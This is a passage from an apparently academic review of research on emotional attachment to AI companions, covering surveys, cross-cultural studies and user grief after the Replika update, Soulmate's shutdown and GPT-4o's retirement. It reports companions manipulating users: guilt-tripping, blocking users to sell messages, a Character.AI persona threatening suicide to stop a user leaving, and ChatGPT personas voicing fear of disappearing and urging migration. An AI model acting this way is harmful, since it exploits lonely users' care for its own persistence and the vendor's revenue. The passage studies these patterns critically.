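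Another prediction was that telling users "it is only a program" would change little. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, such statements rarely ended a relationship, but they hurt. The Brazilian student said it felt "really bad" when his companion reminded him mid-conversation that she was an AI. The DeepSeek user's companion kept telling her to love someone in the real world, and she begged him to stop until he gave in. Both users already knew they were talking to an AI. The reminder upset them because it came from the persona itself, so it felt like coldness or rejection. A notice from the company at the top of the screen might have bothered them much less.

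*‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026), a theoretical article, proposes that knowledge makes so little difference because people perceive a presence automatically, before they reason about it, whether they are dealing with a spirit or a chatbot. It also argues that animist societies have customs of reciprocity and moderation to govern these dealings, whereas modern users have none.

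The second claim is too strong, because users are making their own rules. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees refuses to "jailbreak" her companion (trick it past its restrictions) because that would feel like hacking him. A forum member worried about pushing a companion into romance against her will. MyBoyfriendIsAI members congratulate one another on engagements and teach newcomers how to look after a persona. Nilsen compares such groups to the friendships people make at dog parks. They give users some of the support that a Nayaka village gives its members, though some users hide their relationships from the people around them, which most villagers don't.

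Many users hide their use of AI companions. A young man whose artist friends oppose AI lied to them about using the app Kindroid, and felt so ashamed that he stopped. Their disapproval affected him more than a reminder would have, but he became lonely and went back to the app.

### Whether a persona can move

All but one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees saw the AI platform as a conduit for their companion. The other regarded Anthropic's Claude itself as her companion, so she had no separate persona to move. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found the same distinction between companion and infrastructure in posts from five forums. This distinction also affects whom users blame. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants held the company or regulators responsible for unwelcome changes. But when a safety update made one woman's companion on Claude refuse intimate conversation, she argued with him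 and accused him of breaking his promise. Gell's account of blame is consistent with both reactions.

Users who see a persona as separate from its host can try to move it. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, several interviewees copied their memory documents and instructions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat, and one moved a companion to a model on a local computer. In 2023, one of Nilsen's interviewees already expected that a bad decision by a company would force users to "create or recreate" their companions somewhere else. These interviews support the prediction that people will try to move a persona to a new host, at least if they are attached enough to join a study. The forum posts suggest that such moves were uncommon before GPT-5, since only about 3 percent mentioned switching platforms.

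A companion may not stay the same after it is moved to another model or updated. One man accepted that his would be "a little bit different" on Gemini. A woman said hers still told her all the same things on Grok but was slightly less poetic. The Maoxiang user wondered after each update whether her companion was still himself or merely another model that had "inherited these memories".

Lin's ethnography is the strongest evidence that these bonds do not transfer easily. She found that people's named versions of GPT-4o were not interchangeable with GPT-5, or even with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. One user tried to rebuild the relationship on GPT-5 and by the third attempt no longer wanted to chat. Lin concludes that the bond lay in the history the user and persona had built together. A fresh copy of GPT-4o lacked this history, and GPT-5 could be given notes about it but responded to them differently.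 For these users, the persona seems to have needed both the shared history and GPT-4o's way of responding.

The Ojibwa view, in which a person keeps the same inner self in a new body, fits the users who moved a companion and recognised him. The Amazonian view, in which a new body brings a new outlook, fits the users Lin describes. However, Lin read posts from the first week after the change, when people were most upset and had had little time to rebuild anything. Between October and December, users told Lee and colleagues about successful moves, but by then anyone who had failed and given up might not have wanted to talk about it.

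### Companions that hold on to their users

Chen and Hiniker found that companions kept conversations going, asked for reassurance and made users feel responsible for them. When the Brazilian student said he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was, she said she worried he would stop talking to her once his life improved. The Maoxiang user told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. While a woman was visiting her human boyfriend, another companion sent her notifications asking why she was with him instead.

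The worst case involved a Character.AI companion who insulted his user and told her what to wear. When she tried to leave, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't a real person, but she was badly frightened and has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The clearest link to money came from a user of the app BIMOBIMO, whose companion would get angry and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

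These examples don't show that anyone at a company planned what the companions did. Another user had based the threatening Character.AI companion on a possessive character in a book, though the platform still let the companion threaten suicide. The notes on ChatGPT are harder to explain as a plan to keep customers. Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said their companions asked them to write memory documents, spoke of being "afraid of disappearing" and encouraged a move to another platform, and OpenAI had nothing to gain from helping its customers leave. A chatbot playing a devoted partner may produce these pleas because such a character would talk that way, whether or not they are good for business. De Freitas's audit, which found manipulative farewells on five large companion platforms, is better evidence of a pattern across the industry.

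The commercial interest is nevertheless new compared with spirits and pets. Nayaka devaru also complain of neglect and ask for more offerings, and a dog begs at the table, but no company earns more when people give in. AIBO is a closer precedent, since Sony designed it to love its owners in order to sell robots. But Sony could sell each robot only once, whereas many companion apps charge by subscription or for extra messages, so their makers keep earning as long as the relationship lasts. A member of MyBoyfriendIsAI applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the model behind a companion.

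Nilsen found that Replika users cared for their companions as well as receiving care. They guided and corrected their companions, and after an update damaged the chatbots, some users felt they should stay with them, as they would with a disabled spouse or friend. People can evidently feel needed by a chatbot even though it needs nothing from them, which weakens one reason to doubt that conversation alone could create kinship. A company can also encourage this feeling of being needed.

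It is less clear that the pleading keeps people from leaving. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants broke up with a companion, and five of the seven later returned. They mostly said they came back because they were lonely and had nobody to share things with. Others left when an exam was over or they had recovered from heartbreak, much as couples lose interest in a pet when their lives change. The Replika user who had worried about mathematics felt she no longer needed her companion after the exam. Its farewell made her doubt leaving, but she deleted the app anyway. When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

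## What surveys show about how common attachment is and whether culture predicts it

Surveys can show how many people have an AI companion, which interviews with people who already have one can't. The published figures range from under 10 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because pollsters have measured three different things: using a chatbot for something personal, having tried one for companionship, and feeling a bond with one.

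### What the 27 percent figure counts

According to a much-repeated figure, 27 percent of Americans use chatbots for personal matters. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, called this share "stunning" and gave relationship advice, romantic chats and social connection as examples. The figure comes from an Elon University poll, for which the firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users in May 2026. YouGov then reduced the sample to 4,031 people to match the adult population more closely on gender, age, race and education (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*).

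They defined companion users as people who used a language model at least occasionally and, in the past six months, had used it for any of these purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play or romantic chat.

Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would therefore qualify. Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, reported by 66 percent of the group, while 38 percent had asked for personal advice. Among those who used chatbots only a few times a year, 76 percent had used them for entertainment and 4 percent had discussed their feelings. Newsday's report on the poll mentioned entertainment, but Boles did not.

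The numbers are smaller when surveys ask narrower questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. In the Elon poll, 32 percent of companion users had discussed their feelings with AI. That is about 9 percent of all the internet users in the sample, close to Pew's figure for all adults.

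Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a US survey in which about 25 percent of AI users had turned to AI for emotional support. They also report that only about 3 percent of interactions on general platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Both figures can be right, because someone who asks for comfort twice a year is included in the 25 percent but adds very few interactions to the 3 percent.

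### How many have tried a companion, and how many feel a bond

In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll of 1,437 US adults, just under two in ten said they had used AI for companionship, including about a quarter of those under 30, Cheddar reported. The share was much higher in a US and British survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience with chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. That figure may include people who tried a companion app once out of curiosity, but Axios doesn't give the exact question or the sample size.

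Far fewer of Pasquarelli's respondents felt attached. The share was highest among 25- to 34-year-olds, at under 10 percent. If both figures are roughly right, most young adults who try a chatbot for company don't form a bond with it.

Rainie and Husser asked only the 1,000 companion users about their feelings. Multiplying the percentage who gave each answer by 0.27 gives a rough share of all American internet users. This estimate may be slightly low because it leaves out people who use a chatbot only for work but have grown fond of it.

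| Answer | Share of companion users | Rough share of US adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 10% |
| Strongly agree that they feel connected | 13% | 4% |
| Would feel a personal loss without AI | 38% | 10% |
| Consider AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Have used AI when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Have used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Perhaps one American internet user in ten feels some emotional connection to an AI tool, and about one in 25 feels it strongly. These numbers depend heavily on wording. When the companion users in one survey had to choose one description of their relationship with AI, 17 percent said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Of the same people, 31 percent said yes when asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, and 42 percent agreed that their interactions were "a kind of friendship".

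Attachment in the full sense requires a bond to one particular other, and none of these questions measures that. About half of the companion users said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed, which resembles the use of a safe haven. But the question was about AI in general, and 47 percent of them regularly used two or more chatbots or personalities. Only 19 percent had given a chatbot a name. A person who would feel a loss without AI might miss a persona they love or only practical help, such as with cover letters. A pollster would have to ask whether another chatbot would do just as well to tell these apart.

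Men were slightly more likely than women to be companion users in the Elon poll (30 percent to 24 percent), whereas 11 of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed were women. Among companion users in the poll, 11 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women had used AI for romantic chat.

Most companion users have other people to talk to. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 59 percent of them would rather talk to friends or family, while 11 percent prefer AI. Pet owners, similarly, often have plenty of human company. Loneliness still seems to matter, since 47 percent of the least sociable companion users felt emotionally connected to an AI tool, compared with 26 percent of the most sociable.

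### Whether East Asians are more open to befriending chatbots

Two studies by psychologists, with 1,659 participants in all, provide evidence that cultures differ in how they relate to machines, at least in attitudes. Many people believe that cultures with animist traditions bond more readily with machines. The history of Japan's robot funerals gave reasons to doubt this, but it could not compare countries, so the two studies are better evidence.

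The first study asked 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. Both groups preferred the friend and ranked the chatbot last, but the gaps were smaller among students of East Asian descent, and the differences between the groups were large by the standards of psychology. Students of European descent rated the friend 2.85 standard deviations above the chatbot and the stranger 0.99 above it. The corresponding gaps among students of East Asian descent were 1.60 and 0.23.

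The students then read a conversation after which one speaker reported feeling emotionally connected to the other. Half were told that the other speaker was a chatbot, and half that it was a person. Students of all backgrounds approved less of the bond when it was with a chatbot, but the difference was larger among students of European descent.

In the second study, the researchers surveyed 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan. Americans expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot, while Chinese participants preferred the chatbot. Chinese participants also approved of friendships with chatbots and humans about equally, while Americans approved less of those with chatbots. The results for Japan were mixed. Relative to talking to people, Japanese participants had higher expectations of talking to a chatbot than Americans did. They also approved more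 than Americans did of bonds other people formed, whether with a chatbot or a person, but the two countries did not clearly differ in how much less they approved of bonds with a chatbot.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things. In the Canadian study, their general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain the difference, but a single question about whether robots have consciousness did. They picked out that question after collecting the data, so the second study, whose analysis they specified in advance, is more convincing. In that study, Chinese and Japanese participants were more inclined than Americans to see human qualities in technology, and this accounted for part of the difference in how much the groups expected to enjoy a chatbot's company.

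That result does not establish whether seeing chatbots as more human makes people enjoy them. Enjoyment may come first, as Bird-David's account of animism would lead us to expect. The participants were also imagining a conversation or judging someone else's, and Pasquarelli's figures suggest that far more people are willing to try an AI companion than become attached to one.

Social media posts show a similar pattern for China. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analyses about one million posts and finds that Chinese users generally wrote about chatbots and voice assistants with positive emotions, and often treated them as a source of pleasure. Americans wrote about them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, people felt more positive about chatbots and assistants they perceived as warm. The difference between the countries could reflect the products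 on sale in each as much as the people using them.

### Why surveys about robots disagree

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared Japanese, Chinese and Dutch respondents and found the Japanese significantly more worried about what robots might do to society. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people in Japan see more of robots and so know more about their limitations. This result doesn't fit the idea that an old tradition of finding spirits in things makes people warmer to machines, since Japan should then be warmer to robots as well as chatbots.

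Later results conflict. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which Japanese participants felt more positive about robots than British or Korean participants did, and others in which they trusted robots less than Germans did. Researchers have used greater exposure to robots to explain both Japanese enthusiasm and Japanese worry, so that explanation can't predict which one the next survey will find.

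Part of the disagreement may come from what people are willing to say. Diana and colleagues had 320 Dutch and Japanese participants complete a questionnaire about robots and a test that timed how quickly they paired pictures of robots or humans with good or bad words. The Japanese participants expressed more positive attitudes on the questionnaire, but the timed test showed no such difference. An earlier comparison of Americans and Japanese found the same pattern. Japanese respondents may therefore give warmer answers partly because they have often heard that Japanese people love robots. But nobody knows whether a delay of a few hundred milliseconds in sorting pictures predicts how someone would treat a robot at home.

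### Japanese and English posts about GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users in many countries complained at once. For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito collected 74 posts in Japanese and 76 in English from the first two days. He classed a post as showing attachment if it described the model as something like a partner or friend, or expressed pain at losing its personality. By this standard, 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones showed attachment.

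With so few posts, each percentage would be uncertain by about ten points in either direction even if the posts were a random sample, which is too little to account for a gap of 40 points. But they weren't a random sample, and that is a larger problem. Naito searched for terms such as "4o", and more than 90 percent of the posts came from X, so the result may describe how Japanese and English speakers use X during a controversy. English posts also come from many countries. And since he looked only at people who posted about the change, his percentages don't measure how many GPT-4o users were attached to it.

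Naito's coding rules could have widened the gap too. He excluded jokes that didn't show sustained attachment, and the English posts contained many memes and in-jokes. An English speaker who posted a meme about GPT-4o's funeral may have been just as upset as a Japanese user who wrote about crying all morning. The second coder was GPT-5, the model people were complaining about. Its labels differed from Naito's on 27 posts, often because of sarcasm or memes in English.

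Naito explains the difference without animism, using a theory that East Asians tend to think of themselves in terms of their relationships, while Westerners think of themselves as more independent. That would explain why Japanese users wrote about a lost relationship while English speakers turned to protest or irony. The explanation is plausible, but he had data only on how people wrote, not on how they thought of themselves.

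### Why a national average cannot test a claim about animism

Researchers often use religion to explain differences between countries. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more human than Americans did, and explains this by citing earlier studies in which Chinese people were more inclined to animism. But China and the United States also differ in their chatbots, films, working hours and housing, and any of these could affect how people respond to a machine.

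A difference between countries doesn't show that belief in spirits makes individuals more attached to chatbots. Suppose that 60 percent of people in one country believe that things have spirits, and 20 percent do in another. In the first country, 40 percent of both believers and non-believers enjoy talking to chatbots. In the second, 20 percent of both groups do. The share of people who enjoy talking to chatbots is then twice as high in the more animist country, although believers and non-believers within each country are equally likely to enjoy it. It would also be a mistake to conclude from similar national averages that belief makes no difference. Japan could be no warmer to robots than the Netherlands on average, even if animists in Japan were much warmer to them than other people there.

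Measuring animism in each person avoids this problem. In the Canadian study, students of East Asian and European descent did not differ in animism but clearly differed in how they felt about chatbots, so something else must have produced that difference. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on animism than Americans, but animism explained their attitudes to chatbots less consistently than seeing human qualities in technology did.

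Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, asked 313 people in Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States how strongly they believed that spirits live in things like the sea and mountains. The East Asians scored higher, but region accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between people, so it barely helps predict whether someone holds this belief.

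Individual belief was more informative than country. Participants looked at scenes of a humanoid robot, iCub, doing everyday activities. Germans and Americans with stronger animist beliefs placed the robot closer to a human being, while Koreans and Japanese with stronger animist beliefs were more likely to explain its behaviour by what it wanted or thought. These results give some support to claims about animist people, but much less to claims about animist countries. The Japanese group had only 54 members, and seeing a mind in a picture of a robot is very different from missing a companion.

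These questionnaires also measure belief, whereas much of the fieldwork is about practice. The doll owners Gygi studied might have scored low on the animism scale and still taken a doll to a temple. Testing the relational account of animism would mean asking survey respondents what they do, such as whether they have held a rite for an object or talk to their car, and then whether they have become attached to a particular AI persona.

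## What users wrote when a companion was changed or shut down

Surveys have mostly asked people about AI companions they still have. Two events in 2023 let researchers see how people reacted to losing one. Replika's developer changed how its companions behaved, and a smaller app called Soulmate closed.

### Replika's update and its reversal

Replika's developer, Luka, sold subscriptions for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life that let users engage in erotic roleplay with their companions. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

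Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay in every country, without telling users beforehand. Companions that had welcomed a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users didn't know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

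People who had never paid for erotic roleplay complained too, because their companions' personalities seemed different. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote users who called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". These users could still talk to a companion with the same name, but many felt it was no longer the one they knew.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". AIBO's owners, by contrast, had to find an independent firm to repair their robot dogs. The regulatory case lasted much longer, with Italy fining Luka €5 million in 2025. Boles reports that the app is still banned there.

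### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate's users had no earlier version to return to. When the company announced in September 2023 that it was closing the app, users had about a week left with their companions, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks's *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024) analyses 58 users' answers to open-ended questions she asked in the days before and after the closure.

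The title refers to the ways users understood the loss, which they could see as the end of a piece of software, a partner leaving or a death. Some moved between these views. Most described a metaphorical or literal death. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few people were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many supported one another in online forums.

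One user, Mike, lost a companion called Anne. Banks told Scientific American that users like him knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Their talk of death therefore didn't come from mistaking Soulmate's chatbots for people. This fits the prediction from animism that people can bond with something without believing it is alive.

Most of the 58 users coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, and they often planned this with the companion. This is good evidence for the prediction that people will try to move a persona to a new host. Members of MyBoyfriendIsAI seldom mentioned switching platforms, but most of them still had a working app. Attached users seem much more likely to try moving a companion when a closure leaves no other way to keep it.

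Thousands of people had used Soulmate, though, and those who deleted it without regret had little reason to answer Banks's questions. She also surveyed people around the time of the closure, so her survey could not show whether they still recognised the recreated companions months later.

### How much Replika users expected to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues compared Replika with the other relationships in its users' lives. They asked 101 users recruited through Replika forums about a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite brand, a frequently used app and their Replika. Participants rated how much they could count on each and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They showed how close they felt by choosing from seven pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

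Users rated Replika higher than everything except the close relative on all three measures. But they felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so their high ratings of Replika may partly reflect distant relationships with other people. De Freitas reports that in a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

In another survey, researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. They asked first about disappointment and frustration, then whether participants would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. They used this order because people might otherwise say they would "mourn" an app when they only meant that losing it would annoy them.

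On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika, 55 for a favourite game character and 47 for a favourite brand. Participants expected to be just as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, at about 75 points each, but they expected to mourn Replika more. The mourning ratings therefore help distinguish a service people value from something they think they would grieve for.

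Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey in the company's official online communities, so it probably reached loyal users. Respondents were also predicting how they would feel, and such predictions can be wrong. Several of the couples Shir-Vertesh studied in Israel had been sure they would always treat their dog as their baby, but they did not.

### Posts before and after two updates

In their 2024 preprint, De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted to an actual loss, the Replika update. They used software that classifies the mood of a text to analyse 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, users wrote about 93 posts a day, split about evenly between positive and negative. Afterwards they wrote about 374 a day, with more than twice as many negative posts as positive ones. Posts remained more negative than before for nearly a month.

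The researchers found no similar rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after Replika introduced a new feature in June 2023. This makes it unlikely that the season, or a general dislike of updates, explains the result.

Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1 percent of the total. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. Writers linked the sadness to changes in their Replika in 60 posts and to losing it entirely in 40. The number of posts classified as joyful also rose, but these were mainly jokes, irony, fond memories and tips for getting round the new filter.

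The final version of the research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It added posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the change that set off the #Keep4o protest. In all, the researchers analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. Boles reports these results:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
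| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The larger rise among Replika users may be due to the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the updates also differed in other ways. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, while Luka gave no warning. A companion that suddenly refuses sex also probably feels more like rejection than an assistant that has become less warm.

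The preprint's counts also imply that about 25 percent of Replika posts were negative before the update, not 13 percent. In both versions, the share afterwards is about 38 percent. The two versions cover almost the same weeks, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected or classified the posts. The share of negative posts clearly rose, but we can't be sure whether it rose by about half or nearly tripled.

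De Freitas reports that users of either chatbot who described it as an attachment figure, such as a partner, were more likely to write about poor mental health and to want the old version back. Attachment theory predicts this, though people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to turn to a chatbot for that kind of relationship.

### Who is missing from the posts

We can't tell from a rise in negative posts how many users were upset, because a few angry people can write many posts. The 12,793 Replika posts came from 3,784 people, about one in 660 of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues reported. We don't know how the others felt. Deleted posts are also missing. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, they had to discard 63 percent because the posts had been deleted or removed or contained no text.

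Posts can't establish clinical harm either. Someone who writes "depressed" may have a diagnosable illness or may be very sad for an evening. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people who used AI companions, many of whom had lost one or seen it change. They found that the evidence of severe distress came mostly from people's own accounts and researchers' reading of posts, not from standard clinical tests. Research on pet loss has gone further, since Hyland asked bereaved owners about the symptoms that define prolonged grief disorder. No one yet knows how many AI companion users would have met the same criteria after an update.

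Despite these limits, the posts are good evidence that some people grieved severely, though we can't reliably estimate from them how common this was.

### What makes a companion seem like someone else

De Freitas and colleagues tested which kinds of change upset people by asking 320 users of various AI companions to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would think and act as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and become cold. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the old version.

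| Imagined update | Expected mourning, without a way back | Expected mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to restore the old companion reduced expected mourning, but mourning remained far higher than when the companion hadn't changed. The same option doubled mourning among people whose companion was supposed to be unchanged. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden change. A developer that offers to restore an old version to reassure users might therefore alarm those whose companion hasn't changed.

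Their explanation is that people mourn because they feel the original companion has gone, even though the app still works. Participants who imagined a colder companion tended to say it was no longer the same one. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a survey of actual Replika users soon after the 2023 update similarly found that those who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

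An update can have this effect without making a companion worse. In another experiment, 302 users imagined one of three updates. Expected mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed and 21 if the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 if the companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically more capable than the old companion.

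The fieldwork on animism suggested that a change in how a companion responds would matter a great deal, but a reminder that it is software would matter little. Participants' reaction to a cold companion supports the first claim. Their reaction to the companion with 600 other lovers complicates the second, because a fact about the companion upset them even though the scenario included no worse treatment of the user. Apparently, information can disturb a bond if it concerns the relationship. Most users already know that a companion is a program, but they may not have thought about how many other people have relationships with it.

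These experiments are better evidence about which changes people think matter than about how long anyone would grieve, because all the participants were imagining an update. They also read about a partner's sudden coldness before answering questions about mourning, which made it fairly obvious what answer would make sense.

### Repairs that never end

The family researcher Pauline Boss uses the term ambiguous loss for a loss that nobody can fully confirm or rule out. It can happen when someone is missing but may be alive, or when a person with advanced dementia may seem to have gone even though they are still there. Boss argues that this uncertainty makes grieving harder because people can't acknowledge an ending they aren't sure has happened. Users are in a similar position when a companion still answers to its name after an update but no longer sounds like itself.

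Poonsiriwong and two colleagues at the MIT Media Lab collected posts from five Reddit forums, including MyBoyfriendIsAI and those for Replika and Character.AI. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 posts that might concern the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. They then read about 800 of these closely, in batches, and stopped when they found nothing new in two batches in a row.

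Users reacted very differently to similar updates, depending on what they thought had happened. Many believed that their companion was intact but that the company was preventing it from speaking. One user described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and another thought that an upgrade to Claude had "possessed" a companion. These users asked for help, tried new prompts and looked for ways round the restrictions.

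Some users couldn't stop trying to bring their companion back. One kept loading archived letters and conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain".

Users who thought the companion itself had changed, or had decided to leave them, rarely tried to reverse what had happened. They were more likely to look back on the relationship and mourn it. People who credited a companion with a will of its own seem to have felt they had to respect its decision.

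The word "death" was a poor guide to whether someone considered the loss final. One user who described the loss as a death had "partially" reincarnated the companion on Gemini. A small minority didn't distinguish the companion from its model. One of them, who had an AI family on GPT-4o, concluded that the versions on GPT-5 would have the same memories but "wouldn't be the same beings".

People who ended the relationship themselves generally seemed to find more closure. One had realised with a companion's help that she was transgender, and left because she wanted to live openly offline. Another had become dependent on a companion and worked with a different AI assistant to draw up strict rules, including sending no last message and not looking for a replacement.

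Choosing to leave didn't always bring relief. A married father uninstalled an app in which he played a prince protected by a female knight, because she was taking up too much of his attention. Afterwards he wrote that he felt empty and broken.

This partly supports the prediction from pets, that people resist most when someone else ends the bond. But a fair test would compare users who had once been equally attached, which the researchers couldn't do. People who decide to leave may already care less, or have more to leave for. Part of the link between hope and repeated attempts at repair also comes from why people post, since someone who believes a companion can be fixed has a reason to ask a forum for help, while someone who has given up is more likely to write a reflection. Each post also captures only one moment, so a user who was searching for a fix in August may have let go by October.

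The prediction from robots was that owners would first try to repair and preserve what they had, and that a farewell would help them when this failed. Users of AI companions clearly do try to repair them. But A-FUN could tell an AIBO's owner that a robot was beyond repair, and for some owners this was the end. Nobody can say this with the same authority about a hosted companion, because users can always try another prompt or platform, and the developer may reverse its decision, as Luka did. Seeing the companion as separate from its host lets users try to rescue it, but can also make it hard for them to accept that the rescue has failed.

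### Whether a farewell helps

No trial has tested whether a farewell helps people who have lost an AI companion. The 14 studies that Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed used interviews, surveys, online observation and analyses of posts, and none compared people who had a farewell with similar people who didn't. The review covered only open-access papers, so it could have missed a trial, but the people who propose farewells don't cite one either.

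Soulmate's users had a week to say goodbye, and some held digital funerals, but many were still deeply distressed. They might have felt even worse without that week. Shutdowns in China could have provided a comparison. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companions immediately, while Doubao gave users three months. A study would have needed to measure both groups' attachment before the shutdowns.

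Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed a farewell for a companion app but haven't tested it. They drew the companion as a cloud so that users would expect it to disappear. When a user makes progress with other people, for instance by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests that it may be time to finish. The companion describes its connection with the user as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end". A group ritual then marks the connection as important but not real, and the app reviews what the user has learned about relationships.

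The emphasis on a clear ending follows from Boss's theory. But a user may feel rejected when a companion suggests that they part, just as Replika users did when theirs changed the subject. The researchers also acknowledge that some users have no accepting friends or family to return to. For them, a cheerful message about reaching out could be painful.

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, base their proposals on how therapists end treatment. They cite a study of counselling in which clients who had agreed to stop felt prepared, while those whose counsellor had ended it were more often disappointed and worried. For AI systems that provide mental health support, they recommend warning users from the start that the service may end, repeating the warning as the date approaches and gradually reducing contact. They also recommend giving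 users a copy of their conversations and a plan for coping afterwards. If there is no time for this, they say the system should at least explain why it is closing and direct people to other help.

Kelly and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because a therapist and client can negotiate an ending, whereas a company usually imposes one. They say the benefits of planning for an ending are unproven, and they prefer continued access in some form over even the best-planned goodbye.

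De Freitas and colleagues also favour keeping access, and suggest that developers let users return to earlier versions. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT design, which tries to make the ending unmistakable. Both could be right, since getting a companion back may relieve grief, while hoping for its return may prolong it. A developer about to retire a companion could test this by randomly assigning users to continued access, a clear ending with a farewell, or an ordinary notice. It would need to measure everyone's grief before the announcement and for several months afterwards.

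*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares companion shutdowns with the mourning ceremonies for AIBO, and notes that no settled norms exist for closing a service. Anyone who organises a farewell for a hosted model has to invent a rite, without the customary one that AIBO's owners could draw on.

In 2025, people in San Francisco held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Grief for an AI is often disenfranchised, meaning that others don't recognize it as legitimate. A funeral could give mourners the company of people who take the loss seriously, which many of them lack. But people can also go to a public funeral for a language model as a joke, for the party or to meet people who work in AI. We can't tell from attendance how many people were grieving or whether they felt better afterwards.

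In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models.

Keeping the weights doesn't give users access to the model, which stays on Anthropic's computers. Someone attached to it might be comforted that it still exists, or might find it harder to grieve because the company could bring it back. Boss's theory suggests the second reaction, but nobody has studied how Claude's users responded to the promise.

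The users Lin describes didn't accept a fresh copy of GPT-4o, so restoring access to the old model might not be enough. Most users would probably also need their saved conversations and instructions to get a companion back.

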